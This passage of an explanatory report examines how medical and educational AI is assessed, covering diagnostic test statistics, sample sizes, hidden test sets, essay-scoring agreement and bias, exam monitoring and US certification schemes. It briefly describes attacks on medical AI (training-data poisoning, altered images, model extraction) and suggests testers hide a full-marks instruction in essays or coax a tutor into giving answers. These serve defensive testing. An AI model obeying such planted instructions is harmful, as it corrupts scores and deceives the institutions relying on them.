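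The most important risk with the X-ray software is to a patient whose collapsed lung it misses. When the software moves other images up the list, this patient's image moves down, so the patient may wait longer than before the hospital installed it. The assessor again works from the provider's document and needs enough clinical knowledge to notice if the document omits this risk.

An AI system's predictions can change the outcomes they predict. If patients with high scores get treatment sooner and recover, the hospital's later records may make those scores look like false alarms. The notified bodies ask providers to check for this effect and, if necessary, to follow a group of patients whose care the software does not influence.

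### Where the data came from

The provider has to document which hospitals and machines supplied the images and which images it left out. Someone also had to decide which ones show a collapsed lung. Team-NB and IG-NB ask how many people did this labelling, how the provider trained and checked them, and whether they stayed capable and willing throughout. (Someone labelling the four-hundredth chest X-ray of the day may be neither.)

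Auditors also ask about label leakage, which occurs when the data contains a clue to the answer that would not be there in real use. For example, some X-rays of collapsed lungs show the tube that doctors have already inserted to drain the air. Software trained on these X-rays could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do well in testing but miss the untreated patients the hospital bought it to find. The first Epic sepsis model may have had a similar weakness, since it seemed to pick up signs of what doctors already suspected.

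Once the AI Act's duties apply, a notified body with access to the data could do more than read documents. It could count the images that show tubes, or search for patients who appear in both the training set and the test set. The association Team-NB warned in *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the necessary security measures and data protection agreements might be too demanding for both sides.

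### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Under the AI Act, the provider must test its software against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessor reads the results and may run its own tests before certifying the product and extra ones during later audits.

The two basic measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose the X-ray software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have a collapsed lung.

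| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A radiologist looking at a flagged image wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here it is 180 out of 670, or 27%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition, is 99.8%.

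Predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. If the provider had tested the same software on 5,000 patients with a collapsed lung and 5,000 without, it would have flagged 4,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 95%. The provider could truthfully quote that figure in a brochure and still badly mislead the hospital. Overall accuracy can mislead too, because software that never flagged anyone would be correct for about 98% of patients at this hospital.

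Calibration matters when software reports a probability. The software is well calibrated if, for example, among patients given a 30% chance of a collapsed lung, about 30% have one. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order in which the software ranks patients, so halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged. Poor calibration does little harm in a tool that only reorders a list, but it could mislead a radiologist who sees "80%" beside an image when only half of such patients have a collapsed lung.

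The file also contains a clinical evaluation, because good figures on all these measures do not establish that patients benefit. In it, the provider must demonstrate the expected benefit against criteria set in advance, and either run a clinical study or justify not running one. For the X-ray software, the benefit might be a shorter wait between the X-ray and the radiologist's report. The assessor reads this evidence and judges whether results from one country or group of patients apply to another, but does not normally repeat the study.

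### How many patients a test needs

The notified bodies ask the provider to state how many records it used and why that was enough. MDCG refers only to "a sample of adequate size". An assessor can check the provider's reasoning with a standard formula. To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, the number of patients with the condition must be about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

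The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. For a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 patients after rounding up.

Only patients with a collapsed lung count towards the 139. If 2% of patients have one, the provider needs about 6,950 consecutive patients to find 139 who do. The other 6,811 give a far more precise estimate of specificity, to within about half a percentage point.

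Even 139 patients with collapsed lungs can be too few to show that a product is good enough. Suppose the test must show that the software's sensitivity is above 85%. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the software will pass only about half the time, because the margin of error is five points. Halving that margin takes about four times as many cases, or 554 patients with collapsed lungs and about 27,700 patients in all.

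The provider needs more patients if it wants results for separate groups. With five age groups, each needs its own 139 cases, for a total of 695. If the groups are the same size and the condition is equally common in each, finding that many cases takes 34,750 consecutive patients. Even then, comparisons between two groups are less precise, because the difference between their sensitivities has a margin of error of about seven points.

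A minority that makes up 5% of patients would account for about 348 of the 6,950 people in the original test, and about seven of those 348 would have a collapsed lung. If the software caught six of the seven, its measured sensitivity would be 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to nearly 100%. Even if it caught all seven, the interval would run from 59% to 100%.

With so few cases, a certifier cannot say whether the software works for this minority. It can print the number of cases and the confidence interval on the certificate, so that a hospital serving many such patients knows to run its own checks. It could instead limit the certificate to groups with enough evidence, but that might deny the minority a tool that works for them. Averaging the minority into an overall figure of 90% would be the worst choice, because it hides how little evidence there is for this group.

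The provider would need 139,000 consecutive patients to find 139 cases in this group. Searching several hospitals' archives for known cases is much cheaper, but the provider would then have to recalculate the predictive values for a realistic share of sick patients. Archived cases may also be easier to detect than average, because collapsed lungs that every doctor missed are not labelled as such in the archive.

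Checking a system's results for a minority group also requires knowing who belongs to it. The July amendment, reproduced in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may access the data, yet Annex VII gives the notified body full access to the test data where relevant. A cautious provider might cite that condition to refuse an assessor the records needed to check results for minorities, so the Commission should clarify how the two rules apply together.

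### Hands-on testing at BSI

BSI has carried out more than 125 expert reviews of AI under medical device laws. Circle Cardiovascular Imaging, which makes heart-scan software, reports that BSI's reviewers evaluated its model validation, risk controls and lifecycle documentation. This suggests that they read the company's evidence carefully.

BSI also sells a voluntary service that goes further, described in *AI Algorithmic Auditing and Dataset Testing (AA&DT) for the Medical Imaging Industry* (Roberts, 2025). The provider uploads its model, data set and performance measures. BSI runs its own calculations, drawing on ISO and IEC standards for classification, bias and robustness. It then issues reports and a letter confirming the results, which the provider can show to customers and investors.

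Roberts, a manager at BSI, gives three examples of possible clients. A start-up wants to show that its software for reading retinal images works equally well on Asian and European patients. A company whose software detects irregular heartbeats worries about noisy signals, so BSI tests the software on degraded ones. A third company is about to release a new version of its breast cancer software and wants to compare it with the old one.

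These tests can catch miscalculated figures, software that fails on slightly poorer images, and results that nobody else can reproduce. But BSI uses the provider's own data, so if every image came from two university hospitals, BSI can confirm only that the software works there. A provider may also submit a list of predictions without the model, which lets BSI check the arithmetic but not whether the software produced those predictions.

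The presentation is sales material and exaggerates the need for outside assessment. Roberts tells companies that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment, but the essay company and the university will not. He also recommends the service as preparation for an assessment under the AI Act. BSI's notified body might later carry out that assessment, and its assessors would then be reviewing figures that their colleagues had confirmed for a fee.

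### Test data the provider has never seen

To find out how the X-ray software performs elsewhere, a certifier needs images that the provider has never seen. Team-NB considers independent, well-documented data essential for a notified body's own tests and calls the supply a critical challenge. It saw promise in the European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for sharing health records, but did not expect it to be fully running when the AI Act's duties for devices began.

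Suppose the certifier gathers its own hidden test set, which includes 139 cases of collapsed lung. The first result is trustworthy, but the set gradually loses its value if the company can keep submitting new versions and seeing their scores.

If the company submits 20 versions that all have a true sensitivity of 90%, their scores will vary by chance, and the best will score nearly 95% on average. This assumes the versions' errors are independent, but in practice they would miss many of the same patients, so the gain would be smaller. The company can also use each score to learn which changes help, and keep only those. After enough rounds, it has adjusted its software to these particular images without seeing any of them.

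The simplest remedy is to limit submissions. With two attempts instead of 20, the expected gain from luck falls from nearly five points to about one and a half. The certifier can also report only a pass or a fail, which gives the company much less information but also makes a genuine fault harder to fix. Running the software on the certifier's computers keeps the images from leaking.

The certifier will still eventually need new images, preferably from hospitals and machines not in the earlier set. Replacing the whole set requires 139 new cases. Replacing a third of the images every year would spread out the work, and the certifier could give the retired images to providers for practice.

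### Usability, security and monitoring

To test usability, the provider watches people like the intended users try the software. Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the users understood the instructions and the results, and whether they checked the output or trusted it blindly. The assessor reads the report, and a good one will want to know who took part, because radiologists who helped to design the software will find it easier to use than a junior doctor working at night.

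For cybersecurity, the provider has to consider attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting the training data, altering an image so that the software misreads it, or extracting the model or patients' data. The notified bodies warn that such attacks exploit weaknesses in the algorithm that are difficult or impossible to fix. The assessor mostly reads the provider's analysis and test results, although an assessor with access to the software could also test it with altered images. This part of the assessment matters more because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

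The monitoring plan describes what the provider will do after sale, so the assessor cannot test it yet but can check that it specifies which data the provider will collect and what result would make the provider act. MDCG notes that the AI Act also requires providers to monitor, where relevant, how the software interacts with other AI systems. A plan that relied on complaints would be poor because it would miss errors that nobody noticed, such as an overlooked collapsed lung.

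### Systems that write text

Suppose the X-ray company adds a feature that drafts the radiologist's report. There is no single correct draft to compare it with, and the software may word the same findings differently each time. Medical products of this kind are already in use. BSI describes its client Tonic Easy Medical as one of the relatively few device makers to have put a large language model into a regulated product. The company's platform has more than 200,000 registered physicians.

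Because the output varies, an assessor should run each case several times. If the software leaves out a collapsed lung in one draft out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault. Average quality is a poor guide because a patient gets only one draft, so the assessor should also report the worst one.

At least two clinicians should then grade each draft independently, without knowing which system or person wrote it, using written criteria that separate a clumsy phrase from a dangerous omission. If they often disagree about what is dangerous, the criteria need revising before anyone relies on the grades. Another AI model can grade far more drafts, but someone first has to compare its grades with clinicians' grades.

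If the clinicians find no harmful draft in 300 independent trials, the true rate of harm could still be about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of n harmless drafts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a value of p close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At a rate of 1%, a hospital that produced 50,000 drafts a year would have about 500 harmful ones.

To show that the rate of harmful drafts is below one in 1,000, the certifier needs about 3,000 trials without a harmful draft. If two clinicians spend three minutes each on every draft, grading takes 300 hours of clinician time. The trials must also be independent, which they are not if the certifier saves effort by running 30 cases 100 times each. If the software always treats a given case the same way, the repeated runs add no information, and the rate of harmful drafts across new cases could still be nearly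 10%.

Testing the model alone can also make a system seem far better than it is. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and randomly assigned each person to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or from any source they liked. Participants had to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance.

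In one study, three models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Members of the public using the same models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%, no better than the group without them. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure. The figures may not apply to doctors using a current system, since all three models are now well out of date, but they are still a good reason for a certifier to include real users in its tests.

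### How clinicians act on the output

A radiologist is more likely than a member of the public to recognise a wrong answer, but the benefit of the X-ray software also depends on how radiologists use it. Suppose they find 95% of collapsed lungs without the software. With it, they find 99% of the ones it flags, because they look at those images first and more carefully.

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same software, which flags 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs, and radiologists at both confirm 89 of those 90. At the first hospital, radiologists also find 8 of the 10 unflagged cases, for a total of 97, which is more than they found without the software. At the second, radiologists have come to trust the software and find only 5 of the 10, for a total of 94, slightly fewer than they found without it. An assessor who tested only the software could not tell the two hospitals apart,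 because its sensitivity is 90% at both.

Radiologists could also trust the software too little. With a positive predictive value of 27%, nearly three in four flagged images are false alarms, and after a few months some radiologists may go back to reading the list in its original order. The software would then make little difference, however well it performed in testing.

A provider can look for these effects before sale by having radiologists read images with and without the software. Such a study is worth doing, but the participants know they are being watched and usually have no other patients waiting. To get enough cases in an afternoon, the provider may also include a collapsed lung in every second or third image. In the hospital, only one image in 50 shows a collapsed lung, so it is much easier for radiologists to stop looking for one.

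## What is tested in an education AI system

An assessor can compare the X-ray software's output with what doctors later found in the patient, but for the essay software there are usually only the scores of human markers, who often disagree. ETS, the American company behind the TOEFL English test, had at least two trained raters score each essay in a set from 2006 and 2007. It added a third if the first two differed by more than one point on a five-point scale (Gayed, 2026, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*). An essay that received a 3 from one rater and a 4 from the other was scored 3.5.

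Matching human scores is only part of the test for automated scoring software. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, also ask whether the software suits the purpose of the exam, whether its scores are consistent with independent measures, whether it works on other tasks, and how it affects the people who take the exam, including subgroups. Their detailed guidelines are for software that complements human markers in high-stakes tests. A university that uses the score alone to decide which essays anyone reads relies on the software more than those guidelines assume.

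### What the score means

The essay company has to say what a high score is supposed to show, for example that the applicant will write well at university. This is a claim about validity, and an assessor can check it by comparing the scores with marks for later coursework. The university has no such marks for applicants it rejected. One way to reduce the problem is to run the software on the old essays of students who got in before the university bought it, because its scores cannot have influenced their admission. (Staff still picked those students partly for their essays, so the link with later marks will look weaker than it is.)

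A scoring guide can also reward the wrong things. In the small Korean study *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three literature undergraduates marked six student essays and 24 essays by language models against a 100-point guide. The AI essays scored 18.35 points higher, partly because they got higher marks for formal features and organisation. The students' essays scored highest, or tied for highest, on creativity and natural phrasing, but the markers agreed only weakly on those. If markers can't agree on creativity, software trained to match their scores will learn little about it, but can still reach high agreement with them by scoring the formal features.

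An assessor who tests only the questions that look difficult could miss a system's worst failures. Hardy (2026) analysed 890 results from studies in which language models marked short answers, and found that a task's difficulty for human markers had no detectable effect on how well the models did. Some of the tasks that people found easiest to mark were the hardest for the models.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

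The usual measure of agreement is quadratic weighted kappa. It divides the disagreement between two sets of scores by the disagreement that chance would produce, and subtracts the result from one:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from the human and score j from the software, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Squaring the difference makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

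Suppose a human marker and the essay software each sort 100 essays into three bands.

| | Software: low | Software: medium | Software: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: low | 14 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Human: medium | 5 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Human: high | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Twenty essays are one band out and count 1 each. Two are two bands out and count 4 each, so the observed disagreement is 28. The human rates 20% of essays low and the software rates 60% medium, so 12 essays would fall in that cell by chance. The four one-band cells would hold 12 essays each and the two corner cells 4 each, so the disagreement expected by chance is 48 + 4 × 8 = 80. Kappa is 1 − 28/80, or 0.65.

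The software and the human agree exactly on 78% of these essays, but that figure overstates the software's skill, because software that rated every essay medium would still agree on 60% of them. Its kappa would be zero, compared with 0.65 here. Large errors also lower kappa a great deal. If the two worst essays had been one band out instead of two, kappa would have been 0.72.

### The usual pass marks

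Unlike the device assessors in Europe, people who assess essay software have widely used numerical limits. They come from Williamson and colleagues, and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, set them out:

- Kappa between the software and human markers should be at least 0.70.
- It should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human markers.
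- The standardised mean difference should be no more than 0.15. This is the software's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

The figure of 0.70 comes from the idea that the software should account for about half the variation in human scores (0.70 squared is 0.49), which is a modest standard for a decision about someone's university place. The second limit is stricter where marking is easy. If two human markers reach a kappa of 0.90, software that reaches only 0.72 passes the first limit and fails the second.

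Scoring software can agree closely with human markers and still be poor. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS describe a test question on which the software had a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01, but predicted the "true score" badly. The true score is the average an answer would get from a great many markers. The software's predictions rated 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving everyone the average score. Estimating this requires at least some answers to have more than one human score, so an assessor should insist on a test set that several people have marked.

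Language models vary widely on these measures. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025 and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97, many of them below 0.70. In one study they ranged from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of essays. Because results vary so much, a good result for one model with one set of instructions is weak evidence about another, and an assessor has to test the exact combination that the company sells. Most of the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the low figures may be a poor guide to current products. Only three of the studies looked at primary school pupils, and 53 used essays in English.

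### Passing overall and failing one group

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the university. The software scores 900 of them 0.03 standard deviations too high, and the other 100, who all share a first language, 0.27 too low. The two errors cancel, so the overall mean difference is zero and the software passes.

The error is serious for the group of 100. If staff closely read only the essays that score more than one standard deviation above the average, they should read about 16% of the essays from an average group this way. With the error, they would read only about 10% of this group's essays closely.

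Gayed tested for this in July 2026 with a version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, trained to score essays using 480 examples on two topics. He ran it on 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other topics, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. ETS had published only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so he sorted the model's scores into the same bands. Kappa was 0.702, just above the 0.70 pass mark, but it was below 0.70 on four of the eight topics. The same kind of model had reached 0.828 on essays about its training topics.

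Within each band, the model gave German speakers higher scores than average and Korean and Japanese speakers lower ones. The gap between the German group and either of the other two was nearly 0.9 standard deviations of the scores within a band. Human raters had put 673 German speakers' essays and 188 Japanese speakers' essays in the high band. The model put 86% of those German speakers' essays in the same band, but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. If a university read only the essays that the model put in the high band, it would miss nearly half of the Japanese speakers' essays that human raters had placed there.

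There are two possible explanations. The model may penalise features of writing that come from the first language and should not affect the score. Or the German speakers' essays may really have been better than others in the same band, since a band covers a range of scores. Gayed could not tell which, but he ruled out the number of training essays from each language group as the cause, because the model marked Korean speakers low and Spanish speakers slightly high even though the training set had similar numbers of essays from each (56 and 52). A certifier could learn more by demanding the original human scores. Gayed reports that an earlier study compared average model and human scores directly and found a standardised difference of 0.29 for German speakers, about twice the limit for the whole population.

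Calculating kappa for each group can mislead an assessor looking for bias. In Gayed's results, only the Turkish and Korean groups reach 0.70, and the German group has the lowest kappa, at 0.53. Yet the share of the German group's essays on which the model and the raters agreed exactly was close to the average. Nearly all the German speakers' essays were in the top two bands. When scores bunch together like this, chance alone produces little disagreement, so each error lowers kappa more. The difference in average scores is a better guide to whether the software favours a group.

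### How much depends on the score

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. ETS's software and its human raters gave noticeably different average scores to some demographic groups. This did not harm anyone's result, because ETS used the software only to check the human score. The study did not establish whether the software, the raters or both were at fault. The raters seemed to apply if-then rules, while the software added up weighted features. The same software could have done real damage if its scores had been used as a cut-off, so a certificate should state which use the assessor tested.

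Texas relies on software much more heavily. In spring 2024, software alone scored about 72% of the 9.7 million written answers from the state's school reading and writing tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Human markers gave the final score on the rest, which included a random sample of about 10%, answers that looked unusual, and answers the software had scored with low confidence. Any certifier could usefully copy the random sample, because it provides a fresh comparison with human marking every year.

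Every question met the limits, but Cambium, which built the software, applied them itself. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 proposed requiring an evaluation by an independent body and training data that included disadvantaged pupils, pupils still learning English and pupils eligible for special education.

An average over all essays is also a poor guide to those near a pass mark, where one point can change the result. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a pupil's total is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*. A university with a cut-off score could likewise rescore the essays of applicants close to it.

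### Attempts to fool the software

To test whether essay-scoring software can be gamed, an assessor can take essays with known scores and alter them without improving them. The assessor might repeat a paragraph, replace plain words with rare ones, or add a memorised introduction that would suit any topic. If the software runs on a language model, the assessor should also hide an instruction in the essay to award full marks. None of these changes should raise the score. Shuffling the paragraphs should lower it, and if it doesn't, the score probably doesn't reflect how the argument develops.

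The Texas system gives a zero, without a human check, to essays that mostly repeat themselves, copy at least 80% of their text from the question or reading passage, or have fewer than nine words. Among third graders, who are eight or nine, 9.6% of essays were too short and another 5.4% were mostly copied. Few of these children were probably trying to trick the system. A filter like this is part of the marking, so an assessor should have people read a sample of the essays it rejects.

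An applicant can also have a language model write the whole essay, which may well score highly if the software rewards polish. Many schools and universities therefore want software that detects AI-written text and software that watches pupils during exams.

### Innocent pupils among those flagged

Suppose exam-monitoring software has the same error rates as the X-ray software in the earlier example, so it flags 90% of pupils who cheat and 5% of those who don't. If 2% of pupils cheat, about 73% of the pupils it flags are innocent.

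A teacher who watches a video of a pupil glancing to the left may never find out what was there, whereas a radiologist can usually settle a question about a flagged X-ray by looking at it again.

With 10,000 pupils, the results at different rates of cheating would be:

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest pupils flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
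| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |

An AI-text detector with these error rates could therefore be somewhat useful for homework, where a third of the class may have had help from a chatbot, but could do great harm in a supervised exam. A certifier can measure the error rates but not the share of students who cheat at a particular school, so the certificate should include a table like this one.

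If 2% of pupils cheat and a school wants no more than one in 20 of the pupils flagged by its cheating-detection software to be innocent, the software must flag no more than about one honest pupil in 1,000. By the rule of three, an assessor would have to test the software on about 3,000 honest pupils without a false alarm to show that it meets this limit.

The risk of a false flag grows with the number of exams a pupil takes. If the risk is 5% per exam and the errors are independent, an honest pupil who sits ten exams has a 40% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. But the errors may well not be independent. The software could repeatedly flag a pupil who has a tic, or whose formal English resembles a chatbot's, while never flagging most classmates. A teacher might then take the repeated flags as proof of cheating. The assessor should therefore test the same people several times and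 report how the false flags are spread among them.

Good test data is hard to get. An assessor can measure how many cheats the software catches by asking volunteers to cheat, but they may be clumsier than a pupil with something to lose. False alarms are easier to measure. Exam software can run in a hall where human invigilators are also watching, and a text detector can be tried on essays too old for a chatbot to have written, so that any it flags is a false alarm. The TOEFL essays that Gayed used would suit this well, since they date from 2006 and 2007 and are labelled with each writer's first language. But a detector's maker may have trained it on this public collection, so a certifier would also need unpublished essays.

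### Tutoring software

A tutoring product can be safe and accurate without teaching anyone anything, so an assessor has to test safety, accuracy and learning separately.

To test safety, testers can pose as pupils and follow scripted conversations, including some in which a child working on a fractions problem mentions being hit at home.

To test accuracy, the assessor needs to ask the same question many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 language models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting objects in a picture or putting a list in order. The tasks came in groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each one six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

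| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Each of these models would almost always get at least one of the 16 right, so a single correct answer in a sales demonstration is very weak evidence. A class of 30 pupils may ask a tutor much the same question in 30 slightly different ways. A company that serves schools at low prices may use one of the smaller models, which did much worse.

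The figures exaggerate how often models fail on ordinary schoolwork, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had got wrong. People answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. The pattern of errors is still useful to an assessor. Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others, so testing one version of a question is not enough. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, which matters if pupils photograph their graphs and diagrams. The amount of reasoning a model did before answering also made a big difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 right 68% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 35% at a low one. If a company turned this setting down after certification to save money, pupils would be using a much less reliable tutor under the same name, so the certificate should record the setting.

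The best-known evidence on learning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025), a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The pupils had four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked much like the ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

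Pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. On a later test without AI, the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, and the GPT Base group scored 17% worse. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a crutch.

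The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, but they did not produce a measurable gain on the test. A company that reported only the practice scores could truthfully advertise an improvement of 127%. An assessor should ask for results from a test that pupils took without the software, preferably some time after they last used it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, used a design that a certifier could copy. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without, then took unaided tests immediately and a week later.

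Software changes faster than such trials can be completed and published. By the time the Turkish results appeared in *PNAS*, newer models had overtaken GPT-4, which both versions of the tutor used. A certifier can't demand a new trial for every update, but it can quickly check whether an update has kept the feature that seemed to matter. For a tutor like the guarded one, testers can pose as pupils who plead for the answer, claim that the teacher has allowed it, or say that the homework is due in five minutes, and count how often the tutor gives the answer.

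## Voluntary certificates for hospitals and school products

To award the main voluntary certificates for AI in American hospitals and schools, certifiers examine policies, contracts and training. None of the certificates requires them to run the software. This kind of review takes less time than a test on thousands of patients and can cover any kind of AI. The schemes differ in what they certify and in how much the certifier checks beyond the applicant's paperwork.

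### The Joint Commission's certificate

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits most American hospitals, launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas that the standards cover:

- governance;
- data management;
- reducing risk and bias;
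- monitoring and validating safety, performance and responsible use;
- transparency, education and training.

An assessor might ask, for example, whether the hospital has a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

The certificate covers a hospital or health system, not its software. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme does not evaluate individual products or judge which uses of AI are appropriate. The assessor would find out whether the hospital tracks how many collapsed lungs the X-ray software misses, but not the number itself.

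Any healthcare organisation may apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Healthcare Dive reports that the fee depends on the applicant's type and size. Applicants can prepare with playbooks from CHAI, the coalition that gave up its plan for testing laboratories. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped write the playbooks, which the Joint Commission used to develop the certification. Their involvement probably makes the standards practical, but it may also make them lenient, because hospitals are unlikely to propose rules that they would fail.

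Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, announced on 29 July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor used "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections. This meant picking an AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asking for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data the hospital had used to evaluate the tool and the hospital's risk assessment. The assessor then asked the people who used the tool whether they followed it slavishly, found it helpful or even knew it existed. One emergency nurse said she treated its output as one more piece of information, like a patient's white blood cell count.

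Tracing a tool is much better than reading policies, because it can show that nobody follows a hospital's good rules. The chance of finding a problem depends on how many tools the assessor traces. If a hospital has 100 AI tools and never properly evaluated ten of them, an assessor who traces one at random has a 10% chance of picking one of those ten, and an assessor who traces five has a 42% chance of picking at least one. Choosing the riskiest tools would improve the chance of finding problems in the tools that matter most. But the assessor picks from the hospital's own list, so tracing will miss a chatbot that doctors use without permission.

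The process took three weeks, according to Healthcare Dive, although the health system had been using its internal AI rules for four years. An organisation with its files in order should get through quickly, so a short assessment isn't necessarily lax. But neither Healthcare Dive nor Digital Health Insights mentions any changes Hackensack Meridian had to make, how long the certificate lasts, or whether any applicant has failed.

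### URAC and the American College of Radiology

URAC, another independent American accreditor, offers a similar scheme to companies that develop AI for health care and organisations that use it. It calls the result accreditation, which in American health care usually means the approval of a hospital or company. ISO/IEC would call that certification, and uses "accreditation" for the approval of certifiers.

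Applicants pay for this accreditation too. URAC began selling it on 15 September 2025 (URAC, 2025) and announced that eight organisations had earned it by 4 September 2026. They include pharmacy companies, an online mental health service and a firm that reviews medical decisions, but no hospitals. URAC names the successful applicants but does not report how many it turned down.

URAC says that its accreditation "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness". On the same page, it promises applicants a trusted framework "to show their AI systems are safe, ethical and patient-centered". A hospital buying from an accredited company should rely on the disclaimer, because the accreditation, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers processes and governance. The X-ray company could hold it despite a high miss rate.

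Some of the companies that might apply helped write URAC's standards. According to Raths, in *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation*, the advisory committee included experts from Pfizer, the health technology company Verily, and Aidoc, which sells software that flags urgent findings in medical images. URAC needed people who understood such products, but their employers also had an interest in which requirements the standards left out.

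The URAC scheme offers one example of a certificate changing what an organisation does. RediMinds, an AI consulting firm, was among the first three holders. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, reports that the evaluation prompted the firm to write formal rules for employees' use of unvetted AI tools and to restrict what data they could enter into public language models. Such rules could prevent a leak of patients' records, but Pennic does not report any check on whether employees follow them.

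The American College of Radiology will run a more specialised scheme that assesses how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, beginning with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Radiologists should be better able than general assessors to judge whether a hospital's local checks would show that its X-ray software had started missing small collapsed lungs.

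### What accreditation has done for hospital patients

The Joint Commission has inspected hospitals for decades, so there is evidence on whether its approval of a whole hospital is linked to better results for patients. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, American hospitals must either pay a private accreditor or be inspected by a state agency. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals, 2,847 of them accredited by the Joint Commission, with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The figures below allow for differences between patients and between hospitals, including hospital size and teaching status.

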